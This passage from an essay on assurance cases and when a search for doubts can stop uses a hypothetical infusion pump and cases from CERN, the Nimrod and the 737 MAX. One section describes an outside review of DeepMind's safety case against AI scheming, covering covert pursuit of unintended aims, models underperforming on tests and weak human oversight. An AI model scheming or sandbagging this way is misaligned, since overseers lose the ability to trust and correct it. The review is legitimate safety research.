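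- Product: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.922.
- Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.92.

The product is exact if the four claims are independent, but they may not be. For example, a single faulty power supply could disable both the air detector and the alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the product by arguing that people judge each claim assuming the rest of the case is true, but they accept that some readers will find this too optimistic. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one of the four claims is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. When all the doubts are small, the two results are close.

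If the reviewer requires 0.90, the pump passes. She can also work backwards to find the confidence the sideclaim needs, which is about 0.93 under either formula when the three subclaims are fixed at 0.99. She therefore needs good reason to think that the chance of any missing hazards is below about 7%, but she doesn't have to know what those hazards might be. If the team had analysed many earlier pumps in the same way, that would correspond to missing a hazard in no more than about one pump in fourteen.

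The formulas count only the doubts that appear in the argument. If the team had left out the completeness sideclaim, the product would have been 0.97, so the case would have scored higher without its weakest claim. Deleting the branch about air in the line would also raise the product, from 0.922 to 0.931.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect themselves. Under the product formula, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence figures for all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument, so removing any of them raises the result. They reply that deleting a branch the argument needs leaves a step that is no longer deductive. People check the logic before calculating confidence, so they should reject the shortened argument.

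That reply works if people know what is missing. A team that has deleted the branch about air knows that the sideclaim, which says over-infusion and a failed alarm are the only hazards, is false. But a team that had never thought of air would have written the same short argument, believed the sideclaim and calculated the same 0.931.

A vague doubt that somebody has recorded can have the opposite effect. Under a strict approach that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a claim marked "something missing" gets a confidence of zero, and so does every claim above it. Suspecting a hazard can therefore reduce confidence in the whole argument to zero, while a hazard nobody suspects leaves it unchanged. Their software lets people choose a figure in between, which is more sensible but makes the result depend on how worried the reviewer is.

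### The method that replaced the two formulas

Multiplying the confidence in each claim, or adding up the doubts, also makes long arguments look weak. If a step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, each with confidence 0.99, multiplying them gives the conclusion about 0.96. If each of those four claims rests on a similar step, the result is about 0.85. A third layer lowers it to about 0.5 and a fourth to less than 0.1, although the evidence at the bottom is as good as before.

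In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore no longer recommend either formula for general use. They found that confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on what the argument was. Their new method depends on why a claim has several subclaims:

| How the subclaims support the claim | How to combine them | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns, such as one hazard | average, weighted by the size of each share | 90%, 95% and 80%, for shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
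| Each covers the same concerns in a different way | one minus the product of the doubts | 95% from testing and 90% from static analysis give 99.5% |
| Each depends on the success of the ones before | product, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded | 48% for detecting a cyber attack, 81% for then updating the safety case and 56% for then taking the AI system offline give about 22% |

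In every case, the reviewer then multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim. The pump's hazards belong in the first row. The average of three figures of 0.99 is 0.99 whatever the weights, and multiplying by 0.95 gives about 0.94. To reach 0.90, the sideclaim now needs only about 0.91. (Bloomfield and Rushby would also want a share for hazards that occur together, such as air in the line while the alarm is broken. At 0.99, this would not change the result.)

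Because confidence in the sideclaim multiplies everything else, confidence that the pump is safe can never exceed confidence that the list is complete. This limit seems right, but some methods don't impose it. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested one such method on an argument with two hazards. With 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete, it gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When they cut the 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that their own method gives 76.5% and 0.009% in these two cases, although they would reject the second argument as unsound before calculating anything.

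The new method can still give a higher result when the team deletes part of the argument. Suppose the reviewer is only 90% confident about air in the line, and the three hazards have equal shares. The result is about 0.91, but it rises to 0.94 if the team deletes the branch about air. Bloomfield and Rushby again rely on the check of the logic to catch this.

All these figures are also judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress in their 2024 paper that the absolute values mean little. They recommend using the figures to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. The best use here is probably to work backwards to the confidence that the sideclaim needs, because the reviewer then has to decide only whether her confidence is above or below that figure.

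### When more searching costs more than it is worth

The reviewer also needs a reason for choosing 0.90 as her threshold, and this depends on what happens if the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

> risk = *P* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the case is wrong),

where *P* is confidence in the case. Suppose the pump would cause one serious injury per million hours of use if the case is right and fifty if it is wrong. With *P* at 0.94, the overall risk is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 50, or about four per million hours. About three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, so further searching could be valuable.

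Decision theorists measure how valuable. *Information value theory*, which *The Value of Information in War* credits to Ronald Howard of Stanford in 1966, values information by how much better a person's decisions would be on average if she had it. Suppose that putting the pump into use gains 10 if the case is sound and loses 200 if it has a serious flaw, while keeping the old pump counts as zero. If the chance of a flaw is 2%, the expected value of using the new pump is:

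> 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8.

A perfect search would always reveal whether there is a flaw. The hospital would then use the pump only if there was none, for an expected value of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. Without a search the expected value is 5.8, so the perfect search is worth 9.8 − 5.8 = 4, and the hospital should not pay more than that for any real one.

The decision changes when the chance of a flaw reaches 10/210, or about 4.8%. Above that, the hospital should keep its old pump unless it learns more. The reviewer's 2% is only an estimate, but the chance would have to be more than twice that to change the decision.

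The same calculation shows that a threshold of 0.90 is too low for these stakes. If the reviewer accepts the 0.94 from the previous method without adjustment, the chance of a flaw is 6% and using the pump has a negative expected value. She should set the threshold at about 0.952.

Real searches are imperfect. Suppose another month of hazard analysis would have an even chance of finding a flaw if there is one, would never raise a false alarm, and would cost 1. That month is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2, so the team should do it. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 1%, and a second month on the same terms is worth just over 1, so it is barely worth doing. If the second month also finds nothing, the chance drops to about 0.5%, and the team should stop because a third month would be worth only about 0.5.

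When the team stops, new information could still change the decision. If someone discovered a serious flaw the next day, the hospital would withhold the pump. The team stops because another month of searching would cost more than it is worth. This condition is weaker than requiring that no information could change the decision, but people can meet it while some chance of a flaw remains. It also assigns a value to the blanket doubt that the pump may have a hazard nobody has thought of, a doubt that the indefeasibility criterion had to leave out of the set it tests.

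The two conditions may happen to agree. The reviewer decided earlier to count a doubt only if outsiders would give it at least a 1% chance of being true. If the chance of any flaw at all is 0.5%, no particular flaw can reach that figure. But if the harm from a flaw were 20,000 instead of 200, even a 0.5% chance would be far too high for the hospital to use the pump. A fixed standard for credible doubts can therefore be too lax when the harm is great enough.

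False alarms make a search less valuable. Suppose the first month of analysis would also have a 10% chance of turning up a misleading defeater when the pump is fine, and that the hospital would then withhold the pump. The average loss would be 0.98 × 0.1 × 10, or about 1, which reduces the month's value by half.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the manufacturer would lose only 50 from a flawed pump, because patients bear the rest of the harm, a perfect search is worth 1 to it instead of 4. The manufacturer would stop searching before the regulator wanted it to, even if both agreed on the chance of a flaw.

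The calculation also assumed that each month of searching was as likely as the last to find a flaw, which is doubtful if the same people repeat the same analysis.

### From confidence in fault-freeness to long-run survival

The chance of a flaw doesn't tell the reviewer how long the pump would run before the flaw hurt someone. Rushby connects the two with a model that he credits to Strigini and Povyakalo. Let *c* be the confidence that the software has no faults that could cause a critical failure, and let *f* be the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have such faults. Then the probability that it survives *n* independent uses without a critical failure is:

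> *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Fault-free software cannot fail, so it contributes *c* however large *n* is. Faulty software may survive for a while, but its contribution shrinks with every use. Suppose *c* is 0.9 and faulty pump software would fail about once in a thousand infusions. The probability of surviving a thousand infusions is about 0.94, and the probability of surviving ten thousand is about 0.90. It never drops below *c*.

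This makes the requirements for assurance much more modest. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, without relying on any confidence that the system has no faults, one would have to show that it fails no more than about once in 100,000 demands. A 90% chance that it has no faults gives at least the same assurance.

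Being at least 90% confident that software has no faults is not enough if a fault could be disastrous. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people would probably not accept aircraft software with a 10% chance of faults if those faults would cause a catastrophic failure on one flight in a hundred. The developers need some evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had faults, and failure-free operation can provide it.

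To predict future survival from past operation, a reviewer normally has to estimate how likely each possible value of *f* is, which experts have little experience of doing. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this by finding the worst case. If faulty software would fail on nearly every use, a few successful uses would show that it has no faults, and if it would almost never fail, the faults hardly matter. So the most pessimistic prediction comes from a value in between, and they prove that no other set of assumptions about *f* gives a worse one. If a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars has run for a year without failure and *c* is 0.9, the chance of another such year is more than 95% even in the worst case. If *c* is only 0.5, the chance is still above 80%.

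Rushby reports that, for *c* above 0.9, survival stays well above the floor if failure-free experience covers more than a tenth of the uses in question. He calls the analysis the only one he knows that gives a credible scientific account of how certification works in practice. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) had proposed testing the theory by experiment. Simply counting faults and failures would not work, because people expect to find neither in safety-critical software of the required quality.

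The floor protects only against the faults that *c* covers. As far as Rushby knows, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 Max crashes did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. Similarly, the pump's software could be perfect and a drug could still form crystals in the tubing. Rushby says the analysis also applies to whole systems, with suitable adjustments. For the whole pump, *c* must include confidence in the completeness sideclaim, so the reviewer still has to estimate how likely a missing hazard is.

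The figure of 0.9 is hard to justify directly. Bloomfield and Rushby say that it may be hard to reach with general methods of calculating confidence, and they expect people to make the final judgement by considering the case as a whole. Rushby suggests supporting the figure with a separate assurance case based largely on how well the same or similar methods have worked before.

He also says 0.9 could mean in practice that if ten systems passed the same kind of evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure in operation. Strictly, it means that one system in ten is faulty on average. If the ten are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that two or more are faulty, though a faulty system might never fail. But they may share a fault. For example, if the makers of ten pumps all used a hazard analysis that omits the keypad, all ten pumps could have the same fault.

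## Testing a finished case by independent review and later experience

A team that stops work on a case because no credible doubt remains is predicting that neither independent reviewers nor years of use will reveal anything that would change the decision. One serious doubt that nobody had considered would show that the team was wrong, but it is harder to show that the team was right.

None of the cases below included a declaration that strong, so they test such predictions only indirectly. But they show how much fresh reviewers can find in careful work, and which kinds of doubt later caused accidents.

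### An outside review of an AI safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which here means an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case covered the use of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argued that to cause severe harm, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it is running in. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

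DeepMind itself listed defeaters of the case and called them important, but still expected the case to hold for the near future.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield is one of the paper's seven authors.

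Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would be swayed by the others. Two of them then examined every element of the argument, taking one branch each, and then criticized each other's work. The team also modelled the system, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

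The check of the argument produced 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted 10 of them:

| Part of the argument | Doubts DeepMind had noted | New doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim | none | it covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument is only about scheming |
| The abilities a model would need | it might have some other superhuman skill, act too fast for people to oversee, or get more chances to do harm than a person would | either ability might be enough alone; the setting might supply what the model lacks, for example through leaked passwords; the cited papers show no consensus on how much situational awareness is needed |
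| Human oversight | it may be weaker for AI than for staff, partly for economic reasons | nothing from actual operation shows that it works |
| The tests | they may be too hard or too specific; the model may have underperformed; there were few human results to compare with | they mainly cover the model without its surrounding tools; the situational-awareness tasks are narrow; the pass mark is arbitrary |

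Half of the list was new, which is a lot for a case that the reviewers praise as unusually open about its own weaknesses. The proportion of new items is probably slightly lower, since the reviewers also quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Some of their other criticisms are about format, such as missing sideclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby list the review as an application of Assurance 2.0 but note that DeepMind's case follows no specific method, so it was unlikely to meet all of Assurance 2.0's rules.

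### Which of the new doubts mattered

The most serious new doubts are about which abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. If it would need both stealth and situational awareness, showing that it lacks either one is enough to rule out severe harm. But if it could cause severe harm with only one of them, or with neither, that conclusion no longer follows from the test results, even if they are accurate.

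In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a security engineer in a hurry gives an AI tool broad access to search for vulnerabilities. The tool writes a patch that passes its tests but introduces a new weakness, which outside attackers exploit on a large scale. Stealth and situational awareness might contribute, but neither is necessary. DeepMind could reply that this isn't scheming, which would save the argument by narrowing its top claim. Someone would then have to address accidents separately before calling the deployment safe.

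The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so the CrowdStrike example qualifies but the Knight Capital one does not. The CrowdStrike update was an accident, but if it could get past ordinary checks, a deliberately harmful change probably could too.

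The doubts about the tests are harder to answer. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks depend on whether the model notices that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as roughly three separate tests. They judge that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably do these particular things, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. They chose not to publish numbers for these judgments because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful, which suggests that a formula may not settle a dispute about evidence.

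The reviewers could not tell whether any of these doubts would have changed the decision, because they could not establish what the decision was. DeepMind may have relied on the case when it deployed the model, or may have meant it only as research. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and it failed that standard even without the new doubts. DeepMind had left its own ten doubts open without estimating the risk they carried or giving a reason for accepting it, so the argument was not closed in the terms of Assurance 2.0.

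The review also came too late to affect the original decision, if there was one. It appeared about eleven months after the case, which DeepMind had limited to the model's immediate successors within four months.

### What the reviewers could not see

DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether the case covered the model by itself or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. They had no hazard log, no target for acceptable risk and no description of how staff would oversee the model. The case cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that oversight works, but the reviewers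 found only a short paragraph of assertion.

To make progress, the reviewers built their own model of the system, with eleven components, only one of which was the language model that DeepMind had tested. This work was useful, but limited access can cause false alarms as well as missed problems, and some of the reviewers' doubts may have good answers in documents they never saw.

The reviewers first read the case alone, and their pooled notes from that reading already covered many of the main problems. Those with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more of them. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it also found several significant points it had not developed. One was that the case covers what a model *can* do but not what it tends to do. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth where monitoring is poor. The team might have pursued these points with more time,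 so a second review would probably find something too.

### A case with 105 defeaters

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the roles were reversed, with outsiders writing the case and people who knew the machine reviewing it.

The Large Hadron Collider sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can wreck the equipment. A machine protection system must detect lost particles and divert the beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds. In the worst case, detecting the loss takes 80 microseconds, passing on the signal takes 120 and removing the beams takes 178, for a total of 378.

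*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) presents an assurance case for this system. The case uses eliminative argumentation, a notation in which defeaters are part of the argument and confidence grows as people remove them. It has 509 nodes (boxes in the diagram), including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. Four engineers built it in about three months, working some 92 days in total. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) later evaluated a version with 506 nodes, which had nine residual doubts and fifteen places marked as undeveloped.

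The engineers considered the main argument complete once every branch ended in a CERN document that could serve as evidence. They left a defeater open if they could find no public document that answered it. Five other engineers then spent two weeks reviewing the argument for consistency and quality. The team also tracked how quickly new defeaters appeared, but used this rate to judge when it understood the machine well enough to ask CERN's experts searching questions.

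This is a sensible rule for finishing a document, but it is much weaker than the indefeasibility criterion. It requires each branch in the argument to reach some evidence, and does not require any for branches that nobody thought of. The pump team could have met the rule with only its original three hazards.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. They disagreed with the team about six defeaters:

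- Two were doubts that the team had listed but dismissed as irrelevant.
- Three were nodes that the team had written as claims and the experts changed to defeaters.
- One was entirely new, and concerned the possibility that the monitoring system might process the beam's energy incorrectly.

The experts confirmed all 102 of the defeaters that the team had judged relevant. Viger and colleagues calculate a precision of 1, meaning no false alarms, and a recall of 102/108, or 0.94. This is a strong result for engineers working from public papers, especially since only one of the other six defeaters was missing from the argument altogether. But this recall counts only defeaters that the team or the experts raised. If both groups had missed another 20, the true figure would be 102/128, or about 0.80, and the study could not have detected this. The three experts are also coauthors of the paper. The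 collider is a mature machine with extensive documentation, and Viger and colleagues expect worse results for newer systems.

The two papers also describe the remaining problems differently. Millet and colleagues wrote that ten defeaters exposed unmitigated risks, and that CERN's experts had confirmed these. Viger and colleagues also counted ten, but called them relevant doubts that the public documents did not explain in detail. The second description seems safer, because the experts could explain how the machine already dealt with five other defeaters that the team had thought unanswered. The team wrote the case to record why the designers of a working machine had been confident in it, so no decision to switch the machine on depended on the answers.

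### Hazards on the list and assumptions behind it

An accident can expose a flaw that every reviewer accepted or ignored. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explains that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited.

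BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, puts its cost at over £400,000 and calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE had listed the fire hazard as H73. Parallel Project Training's summary of the inquiry's findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the case would have identified and dealt with the fire risk, preventing the loss of the aircraft. But the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the case had become a paperwork exercise.

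Somebody had already raised the doubt about the Nimrod, so Assurance 2.0's rule for closing an argument would have been enough to keep the case open, without any theory about unknown doubts. The fire had a numbered entry in the hazard log even though nobody had properly assessed it, which shows how little such an entry proves.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, came closer to the problem that the indefeasibility criterion addresses. Both involved software called MCAS, whose purpose Rushby explains in SRI International's *Assurance Cases*. The MAX's engines sit high and far in front of the wing, and as the nose rises, the air flowing round them pushes it up further. The pilot then needs less pull on the control column to keep raising the nose, which breaks a certification rule. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on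 the tail, to push the nose down.

If Rushby is right that the fault lay in the requirements, a reviewer could have refuted every defeater she raised against the code and still missed it. The weak point was an assumption about the rest of the aircraft, which Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) traces back sixty years to the Boeing 707. Boeing assumed that if the stabilizer started moving by itself, the pilot would normally stop it early. Moving the control column was enough to do that on earlier Boeings, but on the MAX, MCAS overrode the switch that made this work.

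Sixty years of service was real evidence, but it came from aircraft on which the switch still worked. In Rushby's terms this looks like noetic defeat, as when flow tests are run on the wrong prototype. Whether or not anyone raised the doubt at the time, a reviewer can look for similar ones by asking what has changed since people last relied on each assumption that a case has inherited.

### Doubts from language models

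People who have worked on a case for months tend to stop noticing what it leaves out, so researchers have tried asking language models to find the gaps. The first studies, in 2024, used models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which are now far behind the best available. *CoDefeater* tried this on two systems and reported that models could find both known defeaters and plausible ones that people had not foreseen. Viger and colleagues describe other groups' early work more modestly, as showing that models generate defeaters similar to those that people identify. Reproducing a known list shows that a model understands the system, but not that it would find defeaters missed by the people who wrote the list.

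Viger and colleagues also report their own study of six assurance cases from Critical Systems Labs, which employs several of them. Practitioners found the generated defeaters relevant and helpful, and engineers who used a model identified a broader range of doubts than they would have without it. This is the most encouraging evidence so far, because it concerns engineers at work and not just agreement with an old list. But a broader range of doubts may still include none that would change a decision. One of the six cases was the collider case, which has been public since February 2023, so a model trained after that date may have reproduced that case's defeaters from its training data.

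They argue that looking for defeaters is a fairly safe job for a language model. A model that writes an argument may invent evidence and lead the team to believe a false conclusion, whereas an invented doubt mostly just wastes the time the team spends refuting it. That seems right as long as the team treats the model's doubts as additions to its own, but not if the team stops looking because the model's list has ended.

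In February 2025, Gohar and Hunter called the use of language models to find defeaters promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Using the models to review a whole case was still largely untried. *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) proposes this and identifies no earlier system that did it, although several systems already wrote cases or suggested defeaters.

More recent work also tries to automate the sorting of doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) takes defeaters that a language model produced in Viger's earlier research and rates them with a classifier trained on expert judgement and built on BERT, an older and smaller language model. A filter like this is probably necessary, since a model can produce doubts far faster than people can read them. But the classifier may learn the experts' blind spots along with their judgement.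 If no expert had ever worried about keypads, it might rate a doubt about key bounce as poor and hide it from the team.

A more direct test would start with a finished case that has never been public. Its authors would declare that they could find no further doubts, a model would then look for more, and outside experts would judge whether any new doubts would change the decision. The collider study had a similar design, but CERN's experts did the searching instead of a model. They found one new doubt and five misjudged ones.

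### When a reviewer finds nothing

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pump team has missed a serious doubt, and that a reviewer would find any such doubt 80% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If a second reviewer also finds nothing, it falls to about 1%.

That calculation holds only if the second reviewer is as likely as anyone to notice what the first one missed. Suppose instead that half of the doubts the team might have missed are ones neither reviewer could find, perhaps because both learned hazard analysis on the same course and neither has worked on a ward. If the first reviewer finds nothing, the chance then falls only to 13%, and if the second also finds nothing, it falls to between 11% and 12%. It would stay above 11% even if a hundred more reviewers like them found nothing.

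Replacing the second reviewer with a nurse who has spent ten years on wards would therefore probably test the case better than adding several engineers. Language models used as reviewers have the same problem as the engineers. Ten copies of one model had the same training, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the textbooks that the engineers read. If ten models agree that nothing is missing, that should count for much less than ten separate opinions.

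A review that finds no serious doubts is also more reassuring if the reviewers have found some in other cases. Barrett and colleagues found ten that DeepMind had not listed, so if the same team searched a similar case just as hard and found none, that would give some reassurance. Approval from an adviser who has never objected to any case gives much less.

A review that finds no faults also provides no evidence about anything the reviewers had no access to. Barrett and colleagues could not have cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro for use throughout Google even if they had found no fault in the argument, because they did not know who would use it or how staff would oversee it. A reviewer who approves a case should therefore list what she could not examine, since her review leaves any doubts about those things unresolved.

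## Can the criterion be checked, or does it restate the completeness problem?

Under the indefeasibility criterion, the pump team may stop when no credible unconsidered doubt could change the decision. The completeness problem is the difficulty of knowing that a search has found every doubt that matters. The criterion and the problem are so similar that a sceptic could accuse Rushby of restating the problem as a requirement and calling it a stopping rule.

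Rushby answers some of the sceptic's arguments himself. He doesn't discuss others, such as the advantage his wording gives to an unimaginative team, so the best replies to those come from elsewhere in his and Bloomfield's work, or from ordinary statistics.

### Ruling out doubts without listing them

The sceptic's simplest argument is that nobody can check a doubt without considering it. If the team lists its unconsidered doubts to check that none matters, it has considered them, and any doubts it didn't list remain unchecked. Williams made a similar complaint about knowing that a justification has no defeater.

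But people often establish claims about things they have not listed. Rushby's argument that Socrates is mortal needs the premise that all men are mortal. If a reviewer asks for evidence, Rushby suggests taking "mortal" to mean "lives no more than 200 years" and citing historical records of human lifespan. Those records leave out most people who have ever lived, but they are excellent evidence about the rest.

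The pump team has similar options. A mechanical limiter makes a whole class of software faults irrelevant without anyone naming them. For other hazards, the team can use records of how similar systems have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Michael Holloway in which a father reads a case about Tim's driving. The case covers four topics: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether four topics are enough, and want to see statistics about young men's driving. If the statistics showed that 97 out of 100 crashes had causes under these topics, the father would know roughly how much the list leaves out, even if he could not name any of the other causes.

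Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams analyse the pump separately. One finds eight hazards and the other finds six, with four in common. The first team found four of the second team's six, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the hazards, there are twelve in total. Together the teams found ten different hazards, so about two are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because a hazard that one team finds hard to spot is usually hard for the other team too.

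Both methods depend on a representative sample. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the risk of an unrepresentative one with a famous story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, but Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Records of pump failures could mislead in the same way, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and blamed on a pump. If a pump gives a very ill patient slightly too little of a drug and the patient dies, staff may attribute the death to the illness.

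The team can therefore check the criterion without a list of what it has missed, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but the alternatives to such a list work best for systems that resemble earlier ones. For a pump with an unfamiliar kind of controller, records of older pumps might be of little use in identifying the hazards that matter most.

### Where to stop justifying completeness

The team supports its completeness sideclaim with evidence about the hazard analysis. But that evidence is convincing only if the team has considered all the ways a hazard analysis can look good and still miss something. The team then needs another completeness sideclaim, which needs its own evidence, and so on.

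People who work with assurance cases have noticed this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) has a category called "Confidence in Confidence", for participants who pointed out that an analyst might ask whether to trust the assessed level of confidence. The example given there is a stopping rule for defeaters.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, support the "quest for indefeasible arguments" and describe a related difficulty in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*. In their method, each part of a system guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold. On an autonomous ferry, for example, the planning software keeps the ferry in a safe state if it receives data on all the obstacles. They note that assuring that a list of assumptions is complete takes strong knowledge of the technology, and that this knowledge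 emerges from the full assurance of the system. The team therefore seems to need a complete list to finish the work that produces one. In practice it can go back and forth between the list and the tests, since a draft list suggests tests and the tests reveal missing assumptions, but the list can stop changing before it is complete.

Rushby ends the regress by having the team declare its assumptions, give evidence that they are sufficient, and stop there. Frank Ramsey proposed that knowledge must come from a reliable process, and Rushby objects that this "just moves the problem on to the definition of reliable process". The same objection applies to Rushby's own stopping point, because evidence about how well a team carried out its hazard analysis is evidence that a process was reliable.

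A method's track record is a better reason to stop at the method than its wide acceptance, which is not enough because everyone may have learned the same bad habits. The method is the first point in the regress where people can count successes and failures. If the team has analysed 30 earlier pumps in the same way and missed a serious hazard in 2 of them, the reviewer can estimate the chance of another miss at about 7%. Nobody can count how often the new pump's list of hazards has turned out to be complete, because there is only one such list.

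The reviewer can still doubt the record. Perhaps hospitals failed to report some problems, and the true figure is 10%. She could have someone audit the reports, and then doubt the audit, but each further check would probably change the figure by less. The regress does little harm if the corrections keep shrinking. It remains a serious problem if every check has the same blind spot, for instance if neither the analysts nor the auditors ever thought about keypads. And if a method has no record at all, the decision to stop there has no evidence to support it.

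### The advantage of a poor imagination

A team with little imagination can pass the "we cannot imagine any" test early, while further searching might turn up a doubt that delays approval. A manager who wants to pass quickly therefore has an incentive to choose unimaginative analysts and limit the time they spend searching.

The obvious reply is to require evidence of the search. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby write that confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters people have considered and dealt with. They also suggest that software could lower the confidence in a subclaim that nobody has challenged. A team would then gain nothing by not looking, but it could still inflate the count by raising fifty trivial doubts, for example about the colour of the pump's casing. *Defeater Cards* has fields for the source of each doubt, the reviewers' expertise, disagreements,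 and project constraints that limited the response. With these records, a reviewer could see if all fifty doubts came from the same engineer.

A better approach is to weigh an unsuccessful search like any other evidence. Rushby doesn't apply his recommended measure of evidence, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, to the search for defeaters, but it works well there. Let the claim be that no serious doubt is left to find, and the evidence be that the team searched and found none. If the claim is true, the team is certain to find none. Suppose the claim is false:

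- An unimaginative team would still find nothing 95% of the time. The weight of its evidence is (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95), or about 0.03.
- A good team would find nothing only 20% of the time. The weight of its evidence is (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

Both teams can truthfully report that they cannot imagine any further objection, but the unimaginative team's report is worth almost nothing.

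A formula in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper shows why it also matters who searches next. They use it to argue for diverse evidence, such as adding static analysis to testing. If *C* is the claim, *E*₁ the evidence so far and *E*₂ the new evidence, then:

> P(*C* | *E*₂ and *E*₁) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence in the claim. When *E*₂ is another search that finds nothing, the numerator on the right is 1, because there is nothing to find if the claim is true. The new search raises confidence more if it was more likely to find something. Suppose the reviewer is 85% confident after the first search. If the same people look again, they have perhaps a 99% chance of finding nothing, and that result would raise her confidence only to about 86%. A different group, which would catch four out of five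 serious doubts, has an 88% chance of finding nothing, and that result would raise her confidence to about 97%.

These calculations depend on knowing how often a team misses problems. The reviewer could find out by having the team analyze an older pump whose hazards she already knows, or by checking the team's past record. Since Gohar and Hunter report that the search for defeaters still has no standard structure, few teams could give her good figures today.

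If she did have good figures, she could rely almost entirely on the evidence about the search. She could estimate the chance that the team had missed something serious and compare it with the stakes, without asking what anyone could imagine. She would still need the criterion to specify what the evidence has to show, just as a police officer needs a speed limit to judge the reading on a speed gun.

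### Judging doubts that nobody has stated

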